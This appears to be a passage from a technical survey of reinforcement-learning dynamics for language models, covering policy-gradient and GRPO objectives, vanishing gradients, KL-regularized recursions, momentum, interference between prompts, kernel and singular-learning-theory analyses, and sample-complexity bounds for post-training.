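A model with one prompt and two answers isolates the effect of learning from one's own samples. Let p be the probability of the correct answer and θ its logit relative to the wrong one, so that dp/dθ = p(1 − p). Under plain policy gradient the objective is p itself, and θ moves at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying by dp/dθ gives

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

If a label supplies the correct answer, the objective is log p, whose gradient is 1 − p, and

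dp/dt = p(1 − p)²

One unit of time is 1/η steps of size η. The equations differ by a factor of p because a model that samples its own data produces the correct answer only a fraction p of the time.

Policy gradient, which trains on self-generated data, is much slower than training on labelled data at the beginning, when correct answers are rare. Going from p = 0.001 to p = 0.5 takes about 1,013 time units with policy gradient and 7.9 with labelled data. For a small starting value p₀, the times are roughly 1/p₀ and ln(1/p₀), so starting at one in a million takes about a million units with policy gradient and 15 with labelled data. Going from 0.5 to 0.999 takes about 1,000 units under either equation, since both slow down as (1 − p)² when the policy becomes confident. The remaining error then shrinks like 1/t, the rate that Mei and colleagues proved.

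### The objective behind each method

Most policy-gradient methods for language models multiply each sampled answer's ∇log π by a weight. Programmers usually choose the weights to reduce noise. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that for 0/1 rewards the weights also determine what the method maximizes. If the weight depends only on whether the answer is correct and how many of the other samples are correct, the average step for a prompt equals h′(p)∇p for some function h, where p is now the total probability of all correct answers. The method therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over prompts.

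REINFORCE, the original policy-gradient method, weights correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, so h(p) = p. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which for large groups is √(p(1 − p)). Its average step is then ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of h(p) = 2 arcsin √p. For rejection sampling that averages over each prompt's accepted answers, h(p) approaches log p, which again gives the labelled-data equation. According to Davis and Recht, if GRPO divided by the variance instead of the standard deviation, h(p) would be roughly the log-odds.

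| Training signal | h(p) | dp/dt | Time from 0.001 to 0.5 | Time from 0.5 to 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | p²(1 − p)² | 1,013 | 1,013 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | (p(1 − p))^(3/2) | 63 | 63 |
| Labels, or rejection sampling with unlimited samples | log p | p(1 − p)² | 7.9 | 1,005 |
| GRPO with the variance as divisor | log(p/(1 − p)) | p(1 − p) | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Natural policy gradient has the same equation as the bottom row. It rescales the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly each parameter change alters the output distribution. In this example the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which cancels the same factor in the gradient. Agarwal and colleagues prove that in tabular problems the number of steps the method needs does not depend on the number of states or on the mismatch coefficient. But the theorem assumes the exact advantage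 of every action is known, including actions the policy almost never tries. With sampled answers, the update must divide by the probability of each answer, so a rare success produces a very large, noisy step.

Small groups also lose much of the speed shown in the table. With 16 answers per step, the average rejection-sampling step is (1 − (1 − p)¹⁶)/p times the plain policy gradient. This factor never exceeds 16, whereas the log objective's factor is 1,000 at p = 0.001. For GRPO the limit is √15, or about 3.9, compared with 32 at p = 0.001 with unlimited samples. At these average step sizes, raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 68 time units for rejection sampling and 270 for GRPO, several times the values for unlimited samples.

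Researchers disagree about whether any of these objectives is the right one. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calls log p the principled choice, for the same reasons that supervised learning uses it. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain p. They point out that log p corresponds to maximum likelihood only if each prompt has a single correct answer, and that a sufficiently expressive model maximizes every increasing h in the same way, by putting all its probability on correct answers.

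With several prompts, h sets how much each one counts. Compared with a prompt with p = 0.5, one with p = 0.001 gets the same weight on ∇p under REINFORCE, 16 times the weight under GRPO and 500 times the weight under the log objective. The best weighting may depend on how many samples a run can draw. *RL2ML* (2026) defines a family of objectives that runs from expected reward through log p to objectives that give hard prompts even more weight. It cautions that the log objective, though it is the limit for unlimited samples, need not be the best choice for a run of finite length.

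### Prompts whose rewards barely vary

Plain policy gradient learns slowly from any prompt whose sampled answers all score about the same. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient for a prompt is at most

6 · L · c · σ^(2/3)

where L is the number of tokens in the answer, c measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. The average reward does not appear. If nearly every likely answer earns 0.3, the gradient is close to zero even though some unlikely answer would earn 1. In the two-answer model the gradient equals σ², so it vanishes faster than the bound requires.

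Razin and colleagues extend the result to PPO. Adam, the usual optimizer, does not solve the problem either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so such a prompt still contributes a negligible share of the update. Training on labelled data avoids the problem because the gradient of −log p stays large as long as the correct answer is unlikely.

Their experiments used two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on the seven text-generation datasets of the GRUE benchmark. In three of the datasets, many inputs had a low reward that hardly varied. Reinforcement learning barely improved the model on these inputs, and it did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on datasets where such inputs were more common. That comparison alone could reflect other differences between the datasets, but controlled experiments that ruled out poor exploration gave the same result.

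Higher learning rates, a different sampling temperature and an entropy bonus did not adequately fix the problem. A short supervised phase before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1 percent of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96 percent of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. The two-answer equations show why so little may be enough. Training on labels takes p from 0.001 to 0.1 in 4.8 time units, and policy gradient then needs only 13 more to reach 0.5. Without labels, policy gradient takes 1,013 time units to go from 0.001 to 0.5.

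GRPO's division by σ makes the exact gradient proportional to σ instead of σ², but it cannot help when all sampled rewards are equal. At p = 0.001, 98 percent of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and GRPO makes no update from those groups. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks such ties by having another language model find the first mistake in each wrong answer and giving the answer more credit the later that mistake comes.

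Chen and colleagues analyse a two-step problem in which an answer earns 1 if both steps are right and, with partial credit, ½ if only the first is. Suppose the model gets the first step right with probability a and, if it does, the second with probability b. Under plain policy gradient, the gradient for the first step's logit is a(1 − a)b without partial credit and a(1 − a)(1 + b)/2 with it, which is about 50 times as large when b is 0.01. Partial credit halves the gradient for the second step's logit, because success there now adds only ½ to the reward. Chen and colleagues prove that partial credit speeds up GRPO in their version of this problem if the judge makes no errors. In their experiments, partial credit raised average performance across nine reasoning benchmarks, but not performance on every benchmark.

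### GRPO with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives an exact recursion for GRPO's success probability when the objective includes a KL penalty of strength β towards a fixed reference model, usually the base model. Mroueh omits PPO-style clipping of probability ratios, allows the policy to be any distribution, and assumes that training starts at the reference model and that each round maximizes the objective exactly before the next begins.

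Each round standardizes the rewards using the previous policy's mean and standard deviation. As with any KL-regularized reward, the best policy for the round is the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward (here standardized) divided by β. A correct answer's standardized reward exceeds a wrong one's by 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the odds of success in round n are

pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) · exp(1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + s)))

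where p_ref is the reference model's success probability and s is a small smoothing constant that prevents division by zero.

When the reference succeeds 20 percent of the time, with β = 1 and s close to zero, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The first round therefore multiplies the reference odds of ¼ by exp(2.5), or about 12, and the success probability rises to 0.75. The rewards now have a larger standard deviation, so the next round multiplies the reference odds by a smaller factor. The success probability falls to 0.72, then 0.70, and settles near 0.68. This fall after the first round is part of the exact solution and doesn't require noise or an error in the code.

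Maximizing unstandardized reward with the same penalty would give odds of ¼ · e, or a success probability of 0.40. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation, which is 0.47 at the settling point, has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by 0.47. Because the standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is at most ½, GRPO's effective penalty is always at most half the stated value.

The recursion also has an unstable fixed point near 0.94 and a stable one very close to 1. When a run starts above about 0.94, nearly all the rewards are equal, so their standard deviation is tiny and the standardized reward outweighs the penalty. In this example, a run that starts at the reference never gets above 0.94, but a run could if it continued from an already well-trained model and kept the old reference.

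Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above p_ref, so the method improves on the reference if it converges, though it may not. The recursion returns to a fixed point after a small disturbance if its slope there is between −1 and 1, which is a local version of the contraction condition for retraining. At the fixed point near 0.68, the slope is about 0.39, so that point is stable. With β = 5 and p_ref = 0.001, the success probability goes from 0.001 to about 0.35, then 0.0015, then 0.14, and it keeps alternating between higher and lower values. A strong penalty causes this because each round starts again from the reference, and only the multiplier carries over from the previous policy.

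A test on the GSM8K mathematics problems supports the general claim that training improves success more than it supports the recursion. Mroueh trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and β = 0.1, and average success on the test questions rose from 21 to 37.5 percent. Little changed on questions where the model had never succeeded, as the theory predicts. On others, success rose quickly or oscillated, which Mroueh likens to the recursion. But at β = 0.1 the formula predicts that if the reference success rate on a question is at least 0.1 percent, success will exceed 99.99 percent in the first round and stay there. Gradual or oscillating curves at that penalty must come from something else, such as sampling noise or the small number of gradient steps in each round. Mroueh bounds the effect of such deviations, but the bound is informative only if their total over the whole run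 stays small.

### Momentum

The equations so far use only the current gradient. Most optimizers apply momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a weighted average of current and past ones. A coefficient b, typically 0.9, sets how slowly the weights of older gradients fade. In on-policy training, each past gradient was computed on samples from an earlier policy, so with momentum the update depends partly on old data.

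Earlier experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues found no consistent benefit from momentum in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. To explain this, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse natural policy gradient on a single prompt with a KL penalty. With exact gradients, successive updates point in the same direction and shrink as the policy nears its optimum. Momentum speeds up training by averaging in the older, larger updates. Raising the momentum coefficient b always helps up to a limit, beyond which the policy may overshoot.

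Sampling noise can hide this gain. When b and the total amount of training are fixed, the expected gain is proportional to the learning rate η, while the random difference between two runs is proportional to √η. As η shrinks, the chance that a run with momentum beats one without it approaches one half. If b instead rises to keep η/(1 − b) constant, the gain does not vanish and eventually exceeds the noise. In a simulation with ten answers, three of them correct, and η = 1/4096, the average gain was 0.05 standard deviations for b = 0.9 and 3.8 for b = 0.999.

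Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-32B using GRPO and the optimizer AdamW. At step 150, mean validation accuracy over three runs was 44.2 percent without momentum, 44.3 percent with b = 0.9 and 46.1 percent with b = 1 − 10⁻⁹. With b so close to 1, each update uses something very close to a plain average of every gradient since the run began, most of them from outdated policies. The result supports using more momentum, but it does not closely test the theorem, which covers neither AdamW nor a model that learns many prompts at once.

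### Prompts that share parameters

In a network, an update for one prompt changes the answers to others. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, solve the smallest example of this. There are two prompts and two answers, A and B. Answer A is correct for one prompt and B for the other. Each prompt has its own parameter, and a shared parameter favours A over B everywhere. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success probabilities, and write u₁ = p₁(1 − p₁) and u₂ = p₂(1 − p₂). Under policy gradient,

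dp₁/dt = 2u₁² − u₁u₂  and  dp₂/dt = 2u₂² − u₁u₂

The negative term comes from the shared parameter, which the prompts pull in opposite directions. p₁ falls whenever u₂ is more than twice u₁. For example, at p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.3, p₁ changes at a rate of −0.003 and p₂ at +0.069. Training raises success on the better prompt and lowers it on the worse one until the model has nearly mastered the better one. Success on the worse prompt begins to recover only then, from a lower starting point and at a rate proportional to the square of its small success probability, so the learning curve has a long plateau between the two improvements.

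With labelled data, the same parameters and conflict give rates of about +0.10 for both prompts at that point, and Schaul and colleagues prove that no plateau can occur. They therefore attribute plateaus to the combination of interference and self-generated data. In their simulations, the plateaus disappeared when they removed interference by giving each prompt its own network, or removed self-generated data by sampling answers uniformly at random. Uniform sampling is impractical for text because almost every random string is wrong. With eight prompts and eight answers, training passed through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before.

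With two prompts, the choice of objective can affect whether p₁ rises or falls, which it cannot do for a single prompt. With GRPO's weights in the large-group limit, the equation for the first prompt becomes dp₁/dt = u₁(2√u₁ − √u₂), so p₁ falls only when u₂ is more than four times u₁. In the example, p₁ rises slowly, at a rate of 0.013. Emphasizing hard prompts therefore shrinks the region in which one prompt suppresses another, but does not eliminate it.

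Sharing a parameter can also speed up learning. If A is the correct answer to both prompts, the parameter pushes them the same way and the u₁u₂ term becomes positive. A prompt at p₁ = 0.001 then improves about 125 times faster when p₂ = 0.5 than when the second prompt is already solved. The two-answer estimate of 1,013 time units can therefore be far too long for a hard prompt that resembles easier ones, and too short for a prompt that conflicts with them.

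Shared parameters also remove the guarantee of reaching the best policy, since the network may be unable to represent it. For natural policy gradient, Agarwal and colleagues bound the remaining performance gap by a sum of terms, one of which contains the product of the network's approximation error and the mismatch coefficient. A network that fits well on the states its policy visits can still perform poorly if the best policy mostly visits other states.

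## Theories of how the network changes under reinforcement learning

In Schaul and colleagues' example, progress on one prompt could undo progress on another because the two shared a single parameter. A language model shares nearly all its parameters across prompts, so an equation for one prompt's success probability leaves out most of what an update does. A theory of the whole network has to describe how an update on one sampled answer changes the probabilities of all the others.

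### The empirical neural tangent kernel

Let c be a context, meaning a prompt plus the text so far, and let z(c) be the network's logits for the next token. The empirical neural tangent kernel of two contexts is

K(c, c′) = ∇z(c) ∇z(c′)ᵀ

where ∇z(c) holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every parameter. For a vocabulary of V tokens, K is a V × V matrix. Its entries give the amount by which each logit at c moves when a gradient step pushes on each logit at c′. In Schaul and colleagues' example, with one logit per prompt for the correct answer, the kernel is 2 between a prompt and itself and −1 between the two prompts. These are the coefficients 2 and −1 in their equations.

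Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, uses this kernel to describe one step of policy gradient. Suppose the model samples token y at context c′, as part of an answer with reward r. The step pushes the logits at c′ in the direction d = e_y − π(c′), where e_y is 1 for token y and 0 for the rest. To first order in the step size η, the log-probabilities at any context c then change by

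Δ log π(c) = ηr(K(c, c′)d − m)

where m is the average entry of K(c, c′)d, weighted by the probabilities at c. Subtracting it keeps the probabilities summing to one. The full step adds up these changes over the tokens of each answer and averages over answers and prompts.

The last layer of a language model computes the logits by multiplying a feature vector φ(c) by a matrix W, which Tomihari calls the classifier. The kernel therefore splits into a part from training W and a part from training everything else:

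K(c, c′) = (φ(c)·φ(c′))I + W J(c) J(c′)ᵀ Wᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and J(c) is the derivative of the features with respect to the other parameters. The left part, called the representation component, is a single number times the identity, so it copies the push d from one context to another, scaled by the similarity of their features. The right part, called the gradient component, can turn a push on one token into pushes on different tokens in other contexts.

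If the two feature vectors have a positive dot product, then under the representation component a rewarded token y gains more than any other token at c, whatever c is about. Tomihari measured the features at the ends of 500 prompts, where the model is about to begin an answer. The average cosine similarity between prompts was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and the lowest values were 0.25 and 0.04, so the dot product was positive for every pair. Features at positions inside answers were not measured and may be less similar.

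Tomihari concludes that reinforcement learning generally raises the model's confidence, because the model mostly samples tokens it already favours, rewards strengthen those tokens, and aligned features carry the change to other contexts. Consistent with this, the entropy of the first token fell throughout the GRPO runs. However, the argument needs a further condition. The pushes d average to zero over the model's own samples, so confidence rises on average only when likely tokens also tend to earn higher rewards than unlikely ones. In contexts where the model favours a different token, the same push makes it less certain, at least at first.

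Because the representation component treats most contexts alike, Tomihari expects useful learning to come through the gradient component, which contains the classifier W. Tomihari therefore tried training W alone for one epoch of reinforcement learning before training the whole network. In tests on Pythia-2.8B, with another model scoring the answers, training W alone barely raised the reward. But the first epoch of training the whole network afterward reached a higher reward than the first epoch of ordinary GRPO.

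That result is only weak evidence for the mechanism. The classifier-first runs had an extra epoch of training, and the average size of the rows of W differed only in the fourth decimal place. The rows that changed most belonged to the end-of-text marker and to tokens such as "Supplementary" and "Ibid", so the gain may come more from format than from better-targeted learning. The classifier-only stage is more informative about the representation component, which acts alone when only W trains. This stage had a small effect, as Tomihari's account predicts, but the very low learning rate could also explain that.

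The single-step formula holds for whatever kernel the network has at that moment, but predicting a whole run requires an assumption about how the kernel changes. Ren and Sutherland (2024) assume in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable, which they checked for training on fixed data. Reinforcement learning changes the kernel and the sampled answers together. The formula also describes plain gradient steps, whereas Tomihari's experiments used Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter.

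### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland use the same decomposition to study what happens when training penalizes an output. They analyse the case in which only the output layer trains, so the representation component acts alone. Penalizing one token raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase. The paper proves that the penalized token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. The remaining tokens can lose probability even though training did not penalize them. Ren and Sutherland call this pattern the squeezing effect.

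For a small step, penalizing a token y with probability p_y raises the probability of another token, p, only if p + p_y is greater than the sum of all the squared probabilities. In the model with three answers at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, that sum is 0.46. Suppose again that the second answer is correct. Penalizing the first answer makes the second more likely, because 0.3 + 0.6 is greater than 0.46, and a step of size 1 gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. If the third answer is penalized instead, the second becomes less likely, because 0.3 + 0.1 is less than 0.46, and a step of the same size gives 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The drop in the correct answer's probability is therefore worst when the penalized output was already unlikely and the distribution is sharply peaked.

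Unlikely outputs are common in off-policy data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, and the pairs often come from people or other models. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that even the preferred responses became less likely over time. The lost probability went to tokens the model already favoured, and the summed log-probability of its top-ranked token at each position rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs.

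They then included the rejected responses in the fine-tuning before DPO, to make those responses more likely. This made the model slightly worse at first. But after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT chose this model's answers over those from the ordinary pipeline 69 percent of the time, and Claude did so 60 percent of the time.

Fresh samples lessen the effect because the model penalizes its answers about as often as it produces them. In the example, it samples the first answer six times as often as the third. If each wrong answer gets a penalty of 1, the average change in the logits is

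0.6 × (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.6, 0.3, −0.9) = (−0.18, 0.21, −0.03)

This is the policy gradient calculated earlier for the same three answers. The third answer's penalty still boosts the first answer, but the first answer's own penalties outweigh this boost.

Even when a model trains on fresh samples, penalizing wrong answers can keep similar correct ones from becoming more likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight answers to each question and applied a single GRPO update, restarting from the same model each time. On some questions, the log-probability of the sampled correct answers barely rose or fell. It rose much more when the update ignored the wrong answers. The most affected questions often had wrong answers that were nearly right, or that gave the right result in the wrong format.

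Deng and colleagues trace this to tokens in wrong answers whose features resemble those of tokens in correct answers. Their formula contains the same dot product as the representation component. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives a similar result for models that call tools. In that setting, wrong answers also do more harm if the model assigns them low probability.

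Discarding wrong answers altogether lowered average performance by 1.3 percent in one comparison. For large groups, correct answers supply a fraction 1 − p of GRPO's average step on a question with success rate p, and wrong answers supply the rest, in the same direction. At a success rate of 80 percent, discarding the wrong answers therefore removes four fifths of the average step. Deng and colleagues measured the probability of the particular correct answers in the batch, which can fall while the total probability of all correct answers rises. Their remedy, which weakens the penalty only on the most harmful tokens, improved average scores on mathematics benchmarks for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

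### The RL perceptron

Following a kernel through a long run is difficult, but the whole run can be described exactly if the network is simple enough. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies a student network with D weights w that receives a random input x and chooses between two actions according to the sign of w·x. A teacher with fixed weights w\* defines the correct action in the same way. An episode consists of T inputs. In the basic version, the student receives a reward only if all T actions are correct, and the reward does not indicate which actions were wrong. After each episode, the student adds to w the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the action taken and by the reward. This update is a simplified form of REINFORCE.

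When D is large, random fluctuations average out and two numbers describe the student. Q = w·w/D is its squared length, and R = w·w\*/D measures its alignment with the teacher, whose own squared length is 1. The cosine of the angle between them is ρ = R/√Q, and the probability of one correct action is P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. Let a be the learning rate after a success, and let b be the rate after a failure if failures carry a penalty. With time t measured in episodes divided by D, the equations are

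dR/dt = ((a + b)(1 + ρ)P^(T−1) − 2bρ)/√(2π)

dQ/dt = 2√Q·((a + b)(1 + ρ)P^(T−1) − 2b)/√(2π) + (a²P^T + b²(1 − P^T))/T

If the student's length is held at Q = 1, they combine into

dρ/dt = (a + b)(1 − ρ²)P^(T−1)/√(2π) − ρ(a²P^T + b²(1 − P^T))/(2T)

The left term is the signal, which turns the student towards the teacher. The right term comes from the randomness of single episodes and turns the student away from the teacher.

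The signal contains P^(T−1) because a correct action is rewarded only if the other T − 1 actions are also correct. An untrained student has P = ½, so with T = 13 this factor is 1/4,096. Training therefore begins with a long plateau followed by a rapid rise, and each additional action nearly doubles the plateau's length. A perceptron trained on the correct actions has no such plateau. Patel and colleagues also derive this model's best schedule, which starts with short episodes and lengthens them as the student improves.

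Penalties for failure let the student learn before its first success, but they can also keep it from improving further. With T = 13, a = 1 and no penalty, ρ rises to about 0.96 from any start between 0 and that value. Adding a penalty of b = 0.3 produces two stable points, at about 0.055 and 0.96, separated by an unstable one near 0.33. An untrained student starts near zero and stays at 0.055 once it gets there, completing about one episode in 5,000, compared with 29 percent at 0.96. Patel and colleagues call the regime with two stable points "hybrid-hard". Raising b to 1 leaves only a poor stable point, at about 0.005.

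The trap comes entirely from noise. The signal depends only on a + b, the gap between reward and penalty, while the noise depends on their individual sizes. Dividing both learning rates by ten makes the signal ten times weaker and the noise a hundred times weaker. At b/a = 0.3, this removes the trap but makes training much slower.

Patel and colleagues compared the equations with simulations using 900 weights and found that they agreed closely. Exact REINFORCE with randomly sampled actions behaved similarly. The model also predicts that a lenient rule, which requires only some of the student's actions to be correct, speeds up early learning but lowers final accuracy because it also rewards mistakes.

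They tested this trade-off in two video games. In a modified version of Bossfight, agents trained with four lives learned quickly, but agents trained with one life eventually overtook them. In Pong, agents that had to survive longer to earn a reward learned more slowly. Those that had to survive the longest had not caught up when training ended, so this test confirmed only part of the prediction. Neither game used penalties, so the experiments do not show whether the trap occurs in larger networks.

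The RL perceptron draws each new input from the same Gaussian, whatever the student did before. In a language model, each sampled token becomes part of the next context, and an early mistake can lead to contexts that a better policy would rarely visit. The RL perceptron's student is also linear, so training cannot change its features.

### Singular learning theory for policies

Deep networks can represent the same policy with many different parameter settings. Singular learning theory studies how the amount of this freedom affects learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from supervised learning to reinforcement learning. It measures a policy by its regret, the gap between its expected return and the best possible one.

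Their theory describes an idealized learner that keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings w. After n episodes, the probability of w is proportional to

φ(w)·exp(−nGₙ(w))

where φ(w) is the prior and Gₙ(w) is the regret of w as estimated from those episodes. Other policies may have generated the episodes, so the estimate applies the same probability ratio that corrects a policy gradient for old samples. As n grows, the distribution concentrates on settings with low regret.

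Near a minimum of the regret, the volume of parameter settings whose regret is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero. The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. For a quadratic, bowl-shaped minimum with d parameters, λ is d/2. If half the parameters have no effect on the regret and the minimum is quadratic in the rest, λ is d/4. A low λ means that many nearby settings work almost equally well, and in this sense the policy is simple.

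Elliott and colleagues prove that, for large n, the learner favours the region with the lowest value of

nGₙ + λ log n

Suppose a simple policy has a regret 0.1 higher than a complex one, and its λ is lower by 20. After 500 episodes, the extra regret counts 50 against the simple policy and the lower λ counts about 124 in its favor, so the simple policy is more probable. After 5,000 episodes the figures are 500 and 170, and the complex policy is more probable. The switch comes at about 1,460 episodes, and it is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on the difference between the two figures. Elliott and colleagues therefore predict that training will move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, and that λ will rise at each transition.

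The theorem requires that no episode's return can exceed the best expected return from its starting state. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. Text generation scored by a fixed answer check meets the first condition, because the tokens the model chooses fully determine the reward. A softmax network can only approach an optimal policy, because it never gives a wrong action a probability of exactly zero.

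Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction in an 11 × 11 gridworld where a mouse searches for cheese. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random place in the rest. They trained a 15-layer convolutional network with REINFORCE and estimated λ in 25 runs.

| Stage | Behaviour | Average λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
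| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes directly to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition, regret fell sharply and λ rose sharply. Within the third stage, λ then drifted down although the policy hardly changed, so λ measures something about the parameters that can't be seen from behaviour alone.

The experiment supports the predicted order of the stages more than the proposed cause. Elliott and colleagues chose the main setting because it produced two transitions most often, and in some other settings the network skipped the second stage. Plateaus can also arise from sparse rewards or interference between prompts, without any preference for simplicity. The rising λ is a more specific prediction, but any process that learns coarse behaviour before fine distinctions might produce it. A stronger test would use the measured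 values of λ and regret to predict when each transition occurs. Elliott and colleagues instead fitted the time of the first transition as a function of two settings of the environment and training. The fit described the data well but did not test their formula.

They draw a safety lesson from the second stage. If training stopped there, the mouse would be heading for the corner, even though it would often have found the cheese. By their formula, a policy with the wrong goal can be favoured over the intended one for a long time if it is simpler and its regret is only slightly higher. More training would eventually favour the intended policy, provided that the training episodes distinguish between the two, which they would not do if the cheese were always in the corner.

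The theory assumes that the learner is always in equilibrium, with its probabilities spread over all parameter settings according to the formula. Stochastic gradient descent instead follows a single path from one starting point, and Elliott and colleagues say that its relationship to the idealized learner is an open problem. The theorem covers only local minima of the regret, and a plateau along that path may instead be a region of slow progress.

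The proof also assumes that the sequence of policies that generated the episodes was fixed in advance, which makes the episodes independent. In real training, each policy depends on the episodes before it. The theorem therefore allows data from many policies, but it does not cover this dependence.

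## Sample-complexity bounds and the role of the base model

A sample-complexity bound gives the number of samples a learner needs to bring its error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. An upper bound shows that some algorithm succeeds with that many samples. A lower bound shows that every algorithm of a certain kind needs at least that many on the hardest problem the assumptions allow, though easier problems may need far fewer. For labelled data, setting the Hoeffding margin from the opening section equal to ε and solving for n gives n = ln(2M/δ)/(2ε²). With M = 1,000 candidate models, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that is about 53,000 examples.

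When a model trains on its own answers, that bound applies only to the policy that produced them. Coverage, the probability that the base model already gives to good answers, allows a weaker bound for a better policy. If the target policy never gives an answer more than C times its probability under the base model, an error that averages e on the base model's samples averages at most Ce on the target policy's answers. C also indicates how many samples a search will need. An answer with a base probability of 0.001 appears once in 1,000 samples on average, and a verifier cannot reward it until it appears.

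### Samples and scores

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) separately counts the answers an algorithm draws from a model and the answers it sends to be scored. This matters when scoring takes a lot of time or money, as with human graders or formal proof checkers. The algorithm's target is the policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all prompts and answers, of an answer's probability under the target policy to its probability under the base model.

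Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. If the base model succeeds with probability 0.001, the target policy succeeds 96 percent of the time and C is about 960. If the base model succeeds one time in a million, the target policy succeeds only 2 percent of the time and C is about 21,600, close to the maximum of e¹⁰ for this β. A weak base model therefore lowers the target policy's success rate and increases the number of samples needed to learn that policy.

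Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm has to draw about C answers unless it obtains scores for at least an eighth of all possible answers. They construct a problem with one good answer hidden among many poor ones. An algorithm can sample the base model until the good answer appears, or it can search for parameters that would make that answer likely. The number of attempts the parameter search needs grows exponentially with the number of features, d.

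The number of scores, however, need not depend on C. Foster and colleagues assume that differences in reward are linear in d features of the answers, so scores for a small, varied set of answers are enough to infer the rest. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of answers but at first requests scores only for pairs whose features are new. It then fits a reward function, uses it to reweight the base model's samples, and requests scores for some of the reweighted answers to improve the fit. The number of scores grows with d², while the number of samples grows with C. Producing one answer from the final policy also takes up to about C samples from the base model.

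If a standard conjecture about computational hardness holds, no algorithm that explores only with policies from the trained class can both use few scores and run in polynomial time. Adding an exploration bonus to the training loss would therefore not achieve both in the worst case.

### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model that writes N tokens with k choices for each. A frozen network turns the prompt, the text so far and a candidate next token into a feature vector φ with norm at most 1. The candidate's probability is proportional to exp(w·φ), and training changes only the weights w. Each prompt has one correct answer, which earns a reward of 1, and all other answers earn 0.

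The margin condition requires that some unit-length weight vector w\* score the correct next token at least γ higher than every other token whenever the text so far is correct. A larger γ makes the problem easier.

Training updates the weights w to w + ηr∇log p(y), where the answer y may come from a different policy than the current model. The update leaves out the probability ratio that would correct for this, so it amounts to fine-tuning on each correct answer as it arrives. In this linear model, the loss −r log p(y) is convex in w for every sampled answer. Online convex optimization bounds the average loss over any sequence of convex losses, even if an adversary picks each one after seeing the learner's latest weights, so the proof still holds when the model's own behaviour determines the data.

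The bound comes from comparing the run with one fixed set of weights, w\* multiplied by L/γ, where L is a logarithmic factor. These weights put the correct token's logit at least L above the others, so their loss is close to zero. Their squared length is L²/γ², which gives the 1/γ² in the result. With a suitable learning rate, the run's average loss after T steps is at most about 1/(γ²T), ignoring logarithms. A prompt adds to this loss only when the sampled answer is correct. If that happens with probability at least α on most prompts, the error on those prompts is at most about 1/(αγ²T).

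Reaching error ε in this way takes about 1/(αεγ²) scored answers. A better search turns the product of 1/α and 1/ε into a sum. For each prompt, the learner scores one answer from the current model, and only if it is wrong does the learner go on to sample from an even mixture of the base model and uniform guessing. The run needs about 1/(γ²ε) prompts. The current model gets about 1/γ² of them wrong, and each mistake costs about 1/α further answers. The total is about

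(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

With α = ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, this comes to 20,000 scored answers instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

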